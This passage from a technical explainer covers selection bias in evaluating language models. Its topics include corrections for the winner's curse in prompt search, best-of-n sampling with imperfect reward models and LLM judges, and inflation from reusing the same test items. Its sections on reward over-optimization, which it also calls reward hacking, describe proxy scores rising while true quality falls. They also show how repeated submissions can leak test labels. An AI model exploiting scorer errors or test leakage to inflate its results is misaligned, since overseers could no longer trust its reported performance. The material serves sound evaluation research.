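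The later paper *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduced the *zoom correction*, which adapts to the gap between candidates without needing normal noise. The correction starts from intervals for all candidates, then allots less of the permitted error to those too far behind to matter. If one candidate is far ahead of the rest, its interval shrinks to the ordinary one. In the example, a prompt would have to trail A by about 18 points before the gap made any difference, so the zoom interval is practically the same as the Bonferroni one. The method can also account for shared luck when the developer knows how the errors are correlated, which gives much narrower intervals if the correlation is high.

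The hybrid method seems hard to beat when its assumptions hold. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compared it in simulations with several alternatives, including the zoom correction, and concluded that there was little to gain from seeking better intervals of the zoom type. But the hybrid method assumes normal noise of known size, and Berman and colleagues found that its intervals missed the true value too often in small samples of yes-or-no outcomes, which is the kind of data that a short test with right-or-wrong answers produces.

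### SIREN: reporting the result of a prompt search

The eight prompts in the example existed before anyone scored them. But a prompt optimizer writes new candidates in response to earlier scores, so its final candidates already fit the items it used for scoring. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a procedure for reporting results after such a search.

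1. The developer runs the optimizer and freezes a shortlist of the candidates it produced.
2. The developer scores the shortlist on a separate pool of items and splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Each candidate gets a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is its accuracy on the scoring half, as a fraction, and τ is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the top scorer, and a high one spreads it evenly.
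4. The estimate for this split is the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 for several random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the estimates.
6. For a confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each item contributed to the final estimate, both through the held-out scores and by shifting the weights. It multiplies these contributions (minus their average) by random numbers, adds them up, and repeats this 2,000 times to see how much the total varies.

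The last step, a form of *bootstrap*, imitates drawing a new pool of items without rerunning the optimizer. Weights are easier to handle than a single winner, because one item can change which candidate wins when the scores are nearly tied. In simulations of near ties, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner and at least 93.7% of the time with weights.

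Another simulation had 50 equally good candidates and 500 items. The winner's score was 4.3 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only 49% of the time. Intervals centered on SIREN's estimate contained it about 95% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then tested SIREN on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used 11 language models, four search budgets and two search methods: random search and DSPy, a software library that optimizes prompts. The table gives the average difference, in points, between each method's estimate and a common reference value.

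| | Winner's score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

Measured against the same reference, SIREN's answer to whether the search had beaten the default prompt was correct in 167 of 176 cases. Relying on the winner's score gave the correct answer in 109 of them.

These results compare the winners' scores with the accuracy of SIREN's own weighted rule, which is close to the average accuracy of the shortlist. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, which makes the rule's weights almost equal. For the eight prompts above, the rule at that temperature would give A a weight of 13.5% and H, which scored 13 points lower, a weight of 11.8%. Any winner worth choosing should beat the shortlist's average, so the results do not mean that the winners' scores were inflated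 by one to three points.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods estimate different things, so they also compared each with its own target. In that comparison, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. However, the comparison redraws items from the evaluation pool and treats each candidate's score on the whole pool as its true performance, so it cannot detect whether a candidate scored well on the pool itself by luck. Neither comparison measures how far the winners' scores would fall on new questions.

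SIREN is most useful for comparing whole search procedures, such as different methods or budgets, rather than for evaluating one prompt. A developer who will deploy a single prompt could use the same separate pool as an ordinary held-out set. In one experiment that reran a search on law questions several times, the returned prompts averaged 35.2% on separate items, and SIREN's weighted rule averaged 34.4%. A lower temperature would bring the rule closer to picking the winner but make the selection less smooth, and the method's guarantee depends on smoothness. The guarantee also applies only to the frozen shortlist. Another run of the optimizer could produce a different shortlist, and capturing that variation requires rerunning the search, as nested cross-validation does.

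### Matching the correction to the goal

The best correction depends on how the developer will use the estimate. Berman and colleagues based their largest simulation, with up to ten options, on data from Optimizely, an A/B testing platform, where many of the tested changes have little or no effect. For that setting, they recommend different corrections for different goals.

| Goal | Recommended method |
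|---|---|
| Choose the best option | No correction |
| Be right on average about the chosen option | Cross-fitting |
| Keep the squared error small | Shrinkage |
| Give a reliable confidence interval | Empirical likelihood |

Cross-fitting is nearly unbiased, but its estimates vary a lot from one experiment to the next. Shrinkage adds some bias but reduces this variation, which often makes a single estimate more accurate. The last method, *empirical likelihood*, is their own. For each possible value of the best option's true average, it calculates how much the observed data must be reweighted to fit that value, and it keeps the values that need little reweighting. When the top options are nearly tied, the standard cutoff gives intervals that are too narrow, so the method uses a different one.

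Berman and colleagues recommend no correction for any of these goals when one option is clearly better than the other, because in that case correcting only added noise. That noise can matter when a company wants to know whether a new version beats its current one, since a corrected estimate may be closer to the truth on average but too uncertain to justify a switch.

### When the scores are themselves predictions

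All these corrections assume that each candidate's score would be right on average without selection. Many evaluations in business and public policy don't meet this condition, because they use a fitted model to predict what would have happened under a different decision. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that splitting the sample does not make such evaluations valid.

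One of their examples is assigning refugees to cities. Records show whether a refugee found work in the city where officials sent them, but not whether they would have found work elsewhere. Researchers fit a model that predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in every city, and an algorithm then assigns people to the cities where their predicted chances are best. To avoid the winner's curse, researchers may train a second model on separate data and use it to judge the assignments.

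Evaluating the winner with a second model trained on an independent sample removes the effect of random noise, but not errors that both models make for the same reason. Suppose every refugee has a 30% chance of finding work in any city, but the type of model is too simple and predicts 40% for some groups in some cities. The algorithm sends those groups to those cities. The second model is of the same type, so it makes the same error and also predicts a gain that does not exist. More data does not help if the model is too simple. Flexible models have a similar problem, because the methods that keep them from fitting noise also distort predictions for combinations that are rare in the data. Both models can still be accurate on held-out records, because those records mostly contain the old kind of assignment.

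Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation that closely matched published refugee studies, except that no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The method could therefore have produced such figures without any real gain, though this does not prove that the real gains were zero. The researchers also found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*, and 53 of them relied on a model in this way.

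If officials originally assigned people at random with known probabilities, researchers don't need the model. They can use *inverse probability weighting*, which counts only the people whose actual city matches the one the algorithm would have chosen, and gives more weight to matches that were unlikely. On held-out data this estimate is right on average, but it can be very imprecise when there are many cities, because few people match.

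This problem does not arise when a developer tests prompts on labeled questions, because every prompt answers every question and the developer can check the answers. The problem returns if a trained grader replaces the labels. Two graders trained on separate samples of human ratings may both overrate long answers, and the second would then give high scores to the long answers the first one chose.

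## Best-of-n sampling with an imperfect scorer

In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user receives the highest-rated one. The scorer is usually a *reward model*, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or a *judge*, a general language model instructed to grade them. Its rating is a *proxy score* that stands in for a *gold score*. The gold score is a more trustworthy measure, such as a careful expert's verdict, but it is too slow or expensive to obtain for every answer.

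The candidates are now single answers, and the error in their scores comes from the scorer rather than from a small sample of test items. Picking the highest-scoring answer still favours answers whose scores are too high.

### What a perfect scorer would achieve

If the scorer ranks all answers correctly and there are no ties, the chosen answer beats one more random answer from the same model with probability n/(n+1). Each of the n+1 answers is equally likely to be the best, and the chosen one loses only if the extra answer is the best. Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of the time and best-of-16 wins 94%.

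Selection also changes which kinds of answers users see. Researchers measure the change by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the original model. To calculate it, let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. A random answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1, while the highest of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore makes an answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers. Since ln u averages −1/n for the highest of n, the result is

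ln n − (n−1)/n.

The shift is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as an upper bound, because ties make the shift smaller. The derivation uses only the ranking of the answers, so a bad scorer moves the model as far from its usual answers as a perfect one does.

### Random error and rare large errors

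The simplest model of an imperfect scorer is

proxy score = gold score + error,

where the error is independent of the gold score. If both are normal, applying the reliability rule to the winner's proxy lead over the average answer gives

true gain = expected maximum × σ × ρ,

where the expected maximum is that of n normal draws (tabulated earlier), σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold scores among answers to the same prompt. A perfect scorer has ρ = 1, so the correlation is also the share of the possible gain that an imperfect scorer captures.

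Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call the loss in this model *regressional Goodhart*. It occurs because selection partly favours answers with noise that raises their scores. This makes the winner's score too high, but the true gain keeps growing with n, so generating more answers would never do harm if this were the only problem.

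Rare, very large errors behave differently. Suppose a scorer rates 99% of answers perfectly, but the other 1% have some feature, such as an odd layout, that earns a huge bonus unrelated to quality, and these bonuses vary so much that the answer with the largest one always wins. If none of the n answers has the feature, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ, the scorer picks the best answer. Otherwise it picks an answer of average quality. So the expected gain is 0.99ⁿ times the gain from a perfect scorer.

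The table compares this scorer with a noisy one whose errors are normally distributed and have the same standard deviation as the gold scores. All gains are in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Answers (n) | Noisy scorer, apparent gain | Noisy scorer, true gain | Rare huge errors, true gain | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.77 |
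| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0.92 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 | 3.24 |

Given two random answers, the noisy scorer picks the better one 75% of the time, and the scorer with rare huge errors picks it 99% of the time. But at n = 100 the noisy scorer is the better choice, because extreme scores decide the winner when n is large, and accuracy on random pairs is a poor guide to how reliable those scores are.

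The expected gain also shrinks to zero as n grows whenever the errors have a heavy enough tail, for example if the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x². With normal errors, an error of 6 is far rarer than one of 4, so an extremely high proxy score most likely comes from a good answer with a fairly large error. With a heavy tail, an error of 1,000 is almost as likely as one of 998, so you can learn almost nothing from a proxy score of 1,000 about whether the answer is good.

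### Why fresh items do not help

Scoring the winner on a held-out set removes the inflation that comes from luck with the original test items, but using the same scorer repeats its errors.

If a developer runs best-of-16 with the noisy scorer on 10,000 new prompts and averages the proxy scores of the chosen answers, the result will be very precise but will still show a gain of 2.5 when the true gain is 1.25. Averaging over more prompts doesn't remove this error, because the selection favours answers that the scorer overrates on every prompt.

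If a judge rates the same answer differently from one attempt to the next, averaging several ratings reduces that variation, but it doesn't reduce errors that depend on the answer itself, such as extra points for length.

To measure the true gain, the developer needs gold scores for only a sample of the answers. In this example, gold scores for the chosen answer and one random answer to each of 200 prompts would give an estimate of the gain with a standard error of about 0.1.

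A second automatic judge is a weaker check because both judges may make the same errors, as the two prediction models did in the refugee example. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with classifier-like models that return only probabilities for the permitted grades. On criteria with graded scales, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with the human labels. Passing uncertain cases from one kind to the other improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with ideal thresholds. Each vendor's more capable model repeated the same errors.

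### How much of the possible gain judges capture

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from differently configured models. GPT-5 rated each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the data.

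Across all the answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But choosing the answer it scored highest gave only 21.0% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given. That answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Most of the 0.47 correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get worse answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflect this. Differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. This agreement does not help to choose among four answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27.

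The normal model predicts that a judge with a correlation of 0.27 captures 27% of the possible gain, a little more than the actual 21.0%. It also fits fairly well for five judges that Landesberg compared on a separate sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
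| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Newer models have replaced these judges, but the correlation within prompts is still the number to check. It must be measured on answers as similar to each other as the ones the judge will choose between. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main data, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating good answers from slightly better ones. In a pilot with only 24 prompts, where all the answers came from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection captured 2.2% of the possible gain.

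Ties were part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and in two thirds of the pairs of similar answers it gave both answers the same score. In a test on 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2%. Direct comparison is less attractive for larger n, because comparing every pair among four answers takes six judgments instead of four ratings. In a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the extra judgments, full pairwise comparison did worse than separate ratings. Rescaling the judge's scores to match the reference scores raised the overall correlation but had almost no effect on selection, because it didn't change the order of the answers.

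### When more answers make the result worse

A weak judge choosing among only four answers mostly just misses better ones, but when it chooses among hundreds, selection can make the answers worse. In this failure, called *reward over-optimization* or reward hacking, the judge's proxy score keeps rising while the gold score, which represents true quality, falls.

Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 using a large reward model in place of human raters. This model supplied the gold scores and labelled pairs of answers, from which the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models. They found that the gold score under best-of-n follows

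R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the original model, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the peak is at n = 16, four answers give 83% of the peak gain, 1,000 answers give 37%, and about 4,200 answers give no gain.

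The first term of the formula resembles the normal model, where the gain grows roughly with the square root of ln n. Gao and colleagues attribute the second term mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which strong selection picks unusual answers, unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may still score longer answers higher well past the point where extra length helps. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold scorer was itself a reward model, so the experiment could not show how far its scores were from what people want.

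*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve in training methods that have no separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that, in an idealised model with normal gold scores, the gain is at most about

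σ√(2 × min(K, ln M)),

where K is the KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. (The exact bound also allows for how many of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt.) M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the scorer has no information about the rest. The gain therefore cannot exceed that of picking the best of those 2M.

The researchers tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, much smaller proxies and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they used gold scores to find the n with the highest gain. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, this peak gain closely followed the square root of ln M, although ln M itself fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Under the square-root rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the peak gain by only about 40%. The rule also suggests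 that a developer with few comparisons should keep n small.

#### Competition between right and wrong answers

For problems with a definite solution, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* that if both groups have normally distributed scores, the group means matter most when n is small. As n grows, the group with the larger spread eventually produces the highest score. So if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, accuracy first rises with n and then falls toward zero.

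Suppose half of a model's answers are right. The right answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.4. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers raises accuracy from 50% to about 67%. With 200 answers, the top score averages 1 + 2.51 = 3.51 among the roughly 100 right ones and 1.4 × 2.51 = 3.51 among the roughly 100 wrong ones. Accuracy is then back to roughly 50%, and sampling more answers lowers it further.

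Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point as

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

This gives 23 in the example, but only roughly, because the formula uses the large-n approximation √(2 ln n) and leaves out the share of right answers. The result is very sensitive to the spreads. If the wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, n* would be about 270,000, and over-optimization would never matter in practice.

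In one study, several reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that leads to over-optimization. Accuracy fell at large n in some cases and levelled off in others.

Even where more answers always help, the failure rate falls more slowly with an imperfect scorer than with an exact checker. With an exact checker, selection fails only if all n answers are wrong, so the failure rate falls exponentially with n. With an imperfect scorer whose scores are normally distributed, the failure rate falls only roughly as a power of n.

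#### When best-of-n is the right method

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) ask whether another selection rule could do better than best-of-n with the same answers and scores. They measure success by *win rate*, the chance that the chosen answer beats a random one from the original model. The scorer's error rate, ε, is the share of random pairs of answers that it orders wrongly (a pair tied in only the scorer's ranking or only the true one counts as half an error).

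Best-of-n falls short of any better model the developer would like to match by at most about n·ε·ln(1/ε), plus a second term for good answers too rare to appear among the n. The first term grows with n because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, including one that the scorer overrates. The second term shrinks as n grows. Sriraman and Block prove that no other rule can guarantee a much smaller shortfall than best-of-n with the best n.

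Huang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they measured success by the average gold score. The results differ because rare answers with extreme gold scores can change the average a lot but hardly affect the win rate. Win rate is a sensible goal for a writing assistant. If one terrible answer can do serious damage, as in medical advice, the average is more relevant and the reassuring result does not apply.

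### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that takes the least computation is to generate fewer answers. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 answers when 25% of the training labels were wrong, which is about how often human raters disagree. However, a smaller n gives up gains on prompts where the scorer is reliable, and finding the best n requires gold scores.

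Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on the scores alone. After at least 32 answers, the software fits two normal curves to the scores and treats the group with the higher mean as the right answers. It stops sampling once n exceeds the estimated n*, provided the lower-scoring group has the larger spread. With one reward model that was especially prone to over-optimization, the rule improved accuracy and saved computation on the affected problems, but it did not improve accuracy on the others. The rule can stop for the wrong reason if the scores don't form two such groups, or if the wrong answers have the higher mean.

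Sriraman and Block suggest ranking N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M, where M is fixed. With M = 16 and 160 answers, this means picking at random from the top ten. Generating more answers makes the cutoff more precise without making the selection more extreme, so the performance guarantee no longer worsens as N grows. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives exact results for a similar rule, which keeps drawing until an answer lands in a top share w. Its shift from the original model is ln(1/w) nats, and with a perfect scorer its win rate is 1 − w/2. For the top sixteenth, these are 2.77 nats and 97%, a slightly stronger selection than best-of-16. The developer still has to choose M, and the top-ranked answer often goes unused even when the scorer is very good.

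**Soft best-of-n** also chooses at random, but gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(β × score), like the weights in SIREN. A larger β brings it closer to ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues found in theory and experiments that it reduces over-optimization, especially when the scorer is poor. With a good scorer, it loses some of the gain.

Regularization subtracts a penalty from each score before the software chooses the highest result. Ichihara and colleagues compare a penalty for answers that the original model rarely gives, a penalty for answers whose meaning is far from that of the other candidates, and a simple adjustment for length. The length adjustment did at least as well as the more complicated penalties. They also show that the best choice under a randomised version of the first penalty is the safest choice against an adversary who can lower the scores within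 certain limits. This protection can rule out an unusual answer that really is better, and the developer must set the strength of the penalty.

The protection is limited when errors are heavy-tailed. Yano and colleagues cite Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who argue that a KL penalty cannot eliminate the problem in that case.

**Pessimism.** A pessimistic method lowers an answer's score according to how uncertain the scorer is about that answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this in three steps.

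1. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activity.
2. They measure the network's prediction error on each new candidate. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the typical ones.
3. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and choose the highest result.

The table shows accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks, first at the best n and then at n = 512. Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

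| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better, which suggests that the reward model made the selection worse overall there. The method needs a trained network and roughly as much extra computation per answer as scoring does.

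*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) uses a single batch of N answers to estimate which answer best-of-n would pick most often. On the same question, best-of-n may pick a right answer from one batch of n and a wrong one from the next, but the paper observes that the right answer is often still the most frequent winner.

1. The software draws a random subset of m answers from the batch, with replacement, and notes the final answer of the highest scorer.
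2. It repeats this thousands of times.
3. It returns the final answer that won most often.

The subsets must be much smaller than the batch. If the subset size m equalled the batch size N, the top-scoring answer would appear in about 63% of the subsets and win all of those, so the method would pick the same answer as best-of-n. Setting m to √N, or about 11 for a batch of 128, works well.

With 128 answers per question, the method beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, model and scorer. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it raised one small model's accuracy from 64% to 70%. Taking the most common of the 128 answers, without any scorer, gave 66%. The extra computation is negligible because the subsets reuse existing scores. But if a wrong answer is the most frequent winner, the method returns it almost every time, whereas best-of-n would sometimes be right by chance.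 The method also works only if separate answers can match exactly, as numbers or multiple-choice options can, so it cannot choose among essays.

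## How repeated use of the same test data misleads

Developers usually test some candidates, look at the scores, write new candidates in response and test those on the same items. This *adaptive reuse* can inflate a score far more than picking the best of a fixed list does.

### When the list is fixed in advance

If the developer writes every candidate before seeing any results, a standard guarantee limits the error in all the scores at once.

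1. *Hoeffding's inequality* covers a single candidate. The chance that its score on n random items differs from its true performance by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).
2. The *union bound*, the idea behind the Bonferroni method, extends this to K candidates, even if they share luck. The chance that at least one of them has such a large error is at most K times as large, or 2K·exp(−2ε²n).

Setting this limit equal to δ, the risk that the developer will accept, and solving for ε gives

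ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / (2n)).

For 1,000 candidates, 5,000 items and a 5% risk, ε is about 3.3 points. With at least 95% probability, all 1,000 scores, including the winner's, are within 3.3 points of the candidates' true performance. ε depends on K only through its logarithm, so it rises from 1.9 points for one candidate to just 4.2 for a million.

### Why adaptive reuse is different

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a candidate that doesn't depend on which items are in the test. Suppose a test has 5,000 yes-or-no items, and each label is a coin toss. An answer sheet written in advance has a 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting every item right, while one copied from the labels always does.

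Most adaptive reuse lies between these extremes. A prompt optimizer writes its second prompt after seeing the first one's score. On other test items that score would have been different, and the optimizer might have written a different second prompt. If it ends up testing 1,000 prompts, putting K = 1,000 into the formula leaves out the many other prompts it could have tested if the scores had been different.

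Scores alone can reveal the labels. A developer could answer "yes" to every item, then change one answer at a time and resubmit. Each change raises or lowers the score by 1/5,000, which reveals that item's label. After 500 changes, the developer knows 500 labels and can score 55% by guessing the rest. After 5,000 changes, the developer can score 100%, although accuracy on new coin tosses is still 50%.

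### A majority vote of random guesses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method that gains more from the first few hundred submissions and doesn't target particular items. A slightly stronger version works like this on the 5,000 coin-toss labels.

1. The developer submits 500 random answer sheets and notes their scores.
2. If a sheet scored below 50%, the developer flips all its answers, so that it now scores above 50%.
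3. For each item, the developer takes the answer that most of the 500 sheets give, and submits the result.

The final sheet scores about 60% on average. Blum and Hardt's version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, which would give about 57%.

The explanation for the 60% starts with the score of one random sheet, which has a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 0.71 points. After the flipping step, every score is at least 50%, and the average excess over 50% is √(2/π) = 0.80 standard errors, or 0.56 points. Each sheet is therefore right on any given item with probability 50.56%.

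Of the 500 votes on an item, 252.8 are right on average, with a standard deviation of √500/2 = 11.2. That average is 2.8 votes above a tie, or a quarter of a standard deviation, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

With k sheets, the average lead grows in proportion to k, but its standard deviation grows only with √k. The lead is √(2k/(πn)) standard deviations. While this is small, the final score exceeds 50% by about

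(1/π) × √(k/n).

The table compares the vote with the best single sheet and with the highest score that the fixed-list guarantee allows at 5% risk.

| Random sheets (k) | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Limit for a fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.1% | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| 100 | 51.8% | 54.5% | 52.9% |
| 500 | 52.1% | 60.0% | 53.1% |
| 5,000 | 52.6% | 78.8% | 53.5% |

The guarantee still holds for the random sheets, because the developer wrote them without seeing any scores, but it fails for the vote. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, note that one adaptive step, the final combination, is enough to break it. They describe the change from √(ln k/n) to √(k/n) as an exponential loss in k. They also show that the danger is smaller when each item has more possible answers, because the number of submissions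 needed for a given inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of answers.

Blum and Hardt simulated their version with 12,000 coin-toss labels and used 4,000 of them to calculate the reported score. That score kept improving as submissions increased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. In *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2025) give more weight to sheets of guesses whose scores are further from 50%. They report that with 100 sheets and 1,000 items, the final score is about 10 points too high.

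Rounding the scores does little to prevent inflation. Blum and Hardt prove that inflation still grows with √(k/n) when each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n. For 5,000 items, 1/√n is 1.4 percentage points, so rounding to the nearest whole point, which changes a score by at most 0.5 points, would not prevent this growth.

Developers acting in good faith don't submit random answers, but they often combine whatever scored well. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of this with the same arithmetic. An analyst has n records, each with d measurements that are pure noise around zero. The analyst checks whether each measurement's average is positive or negative, then adds up all the measurements, flipping the sign of those with negative averages. The true average of this sum is zero, but on the same records it averages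 √(2d/(πn)) standard deviations. For 500 measurements and 5,000 records, that is 0.25, the same as the right answer's lead in the vote of 500 sheets.

These are worst cases, and ordinary reuse of benchmarks has usually done much less damage.

### Freedman's paradox

Using the same data for two steps of an analysis can be enough to mislead. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman simulated an analyst who picks the variables that seem related to an outcome and then fits a model using only those. None of the variables had a real relationship with the outcome, but the final model appeared to show one. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the error comes from applying a standard significance test, the F-test, after this selection.

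For example, suppose an analyst has 1,000 records and 100 variables that are all noise. The analyst keeps every variable that passes a loose screen, which noise passes 25% of the time, so about 25 variables remain. The F-statistic would be about 1 on average for 25 variables chosen in advance, but it is about 3 for the 25 that passed the screen. The test then typically puts the chance of noise fitting this well at less than 1 in 100,000.

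The analyst ran only one final test, so a correction for the number of final tests would change nothing. But with other records, different variables would have passed the screen and the analyst would have fitted a different model. A valid correction has to account for every model the analyst might have fitted.

### What no method can protect

A developer could avoid the problem by using new items for every round of candidates, but this quickly uses up the data. Splitting 5,000 items among ten rounds leaves 500 per round. With 50 candidates per round, the guarantee limits the errors to about 10 points, compared with 3.1 points if all 500 candidates were fixed in advance and tested on all 5,000 items.

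Another option is a gatekeeper, a program that holds the items and gives approximate answers instead of exact scores. Theorists have studied how many questions such a program can answer accurately. Each question is about the share of items in the whole population that have some property, such as being answered correctly by a given candidate. An answer is accurate if it is close to that share, not just to the share in the sample.

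Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, prove that no computationally efficient method for answering questions about a dataset of n items can stay accurate on more than about n³ adaptive questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lower this limit to about n². It can't be lowered much further, because Dwork and colleagues had already found an efficient method that accurately answers about n² questions by adding random noise to each answer.

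| Questions and method | Questions answered accurately |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact scores | Exponentially many in n |
| Adaptive, exact scores | About n |
| Adaptive, best efficient method | About n² |
| Adaptive, unlimited computing, few attributes per item | Exponentially many in n |
| Adaptive, unlimited computing, about n² attributes per item | About n² at most |

The proofs work by showing how a hostile analyst could discover which items the gatekeeper holds. They use *fingerprinting codes*, which were invented to trace pirated films. A studio marks each customer's copy differently, and the marks in a pirated copy identify at least one culprit, even if several customers combined their copies to make it. Similarly, the gatekeeper's answers contain traces of the items it used.

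In Hardt and Ullman's version, the analyst needs about n² questions to identify one item. Later questions leave out the items already found, so the gatekeeper has fewer useful items after each round. After nearly n rounds, only a handful remain, and the analyst can easily find a question that the gatekeeper gets badly wrong. The whole process takes about n³ questions. Steinke and Ullman use a code that adapts as it goes and identifies nearly all the items with about n² questions.

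The questions could give the gatekeeper information about items outside its sample. The analyst uses encryption to prevent this, so the results for efficient gatekeepers depend on a standard cryptographic assumption. With enough attributes per item, the limit holds without that assumption, even for a gatekeeper with unlimited computing power.

These limits apply when the analyst knows the population and is trying to cause errors, and when the gatekeeper must answer every question. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for leaderboards, avoids these limits by reporting a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

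### Counting the possible transcripts

We can extend the fixed-list guarantee to adaptive reuse by counting every candidate that could have arisen. The *transcript* is the complete record of the feedback a developer receives. If we hold the developer's own random choices fixed, the transcript determines the next candidate, so there are at most as many possible candidates at that point as possible transcripts. In principle, we could list all these candidates before drawing any test items, so the formula applies with the number of possible transcripts in place of K.

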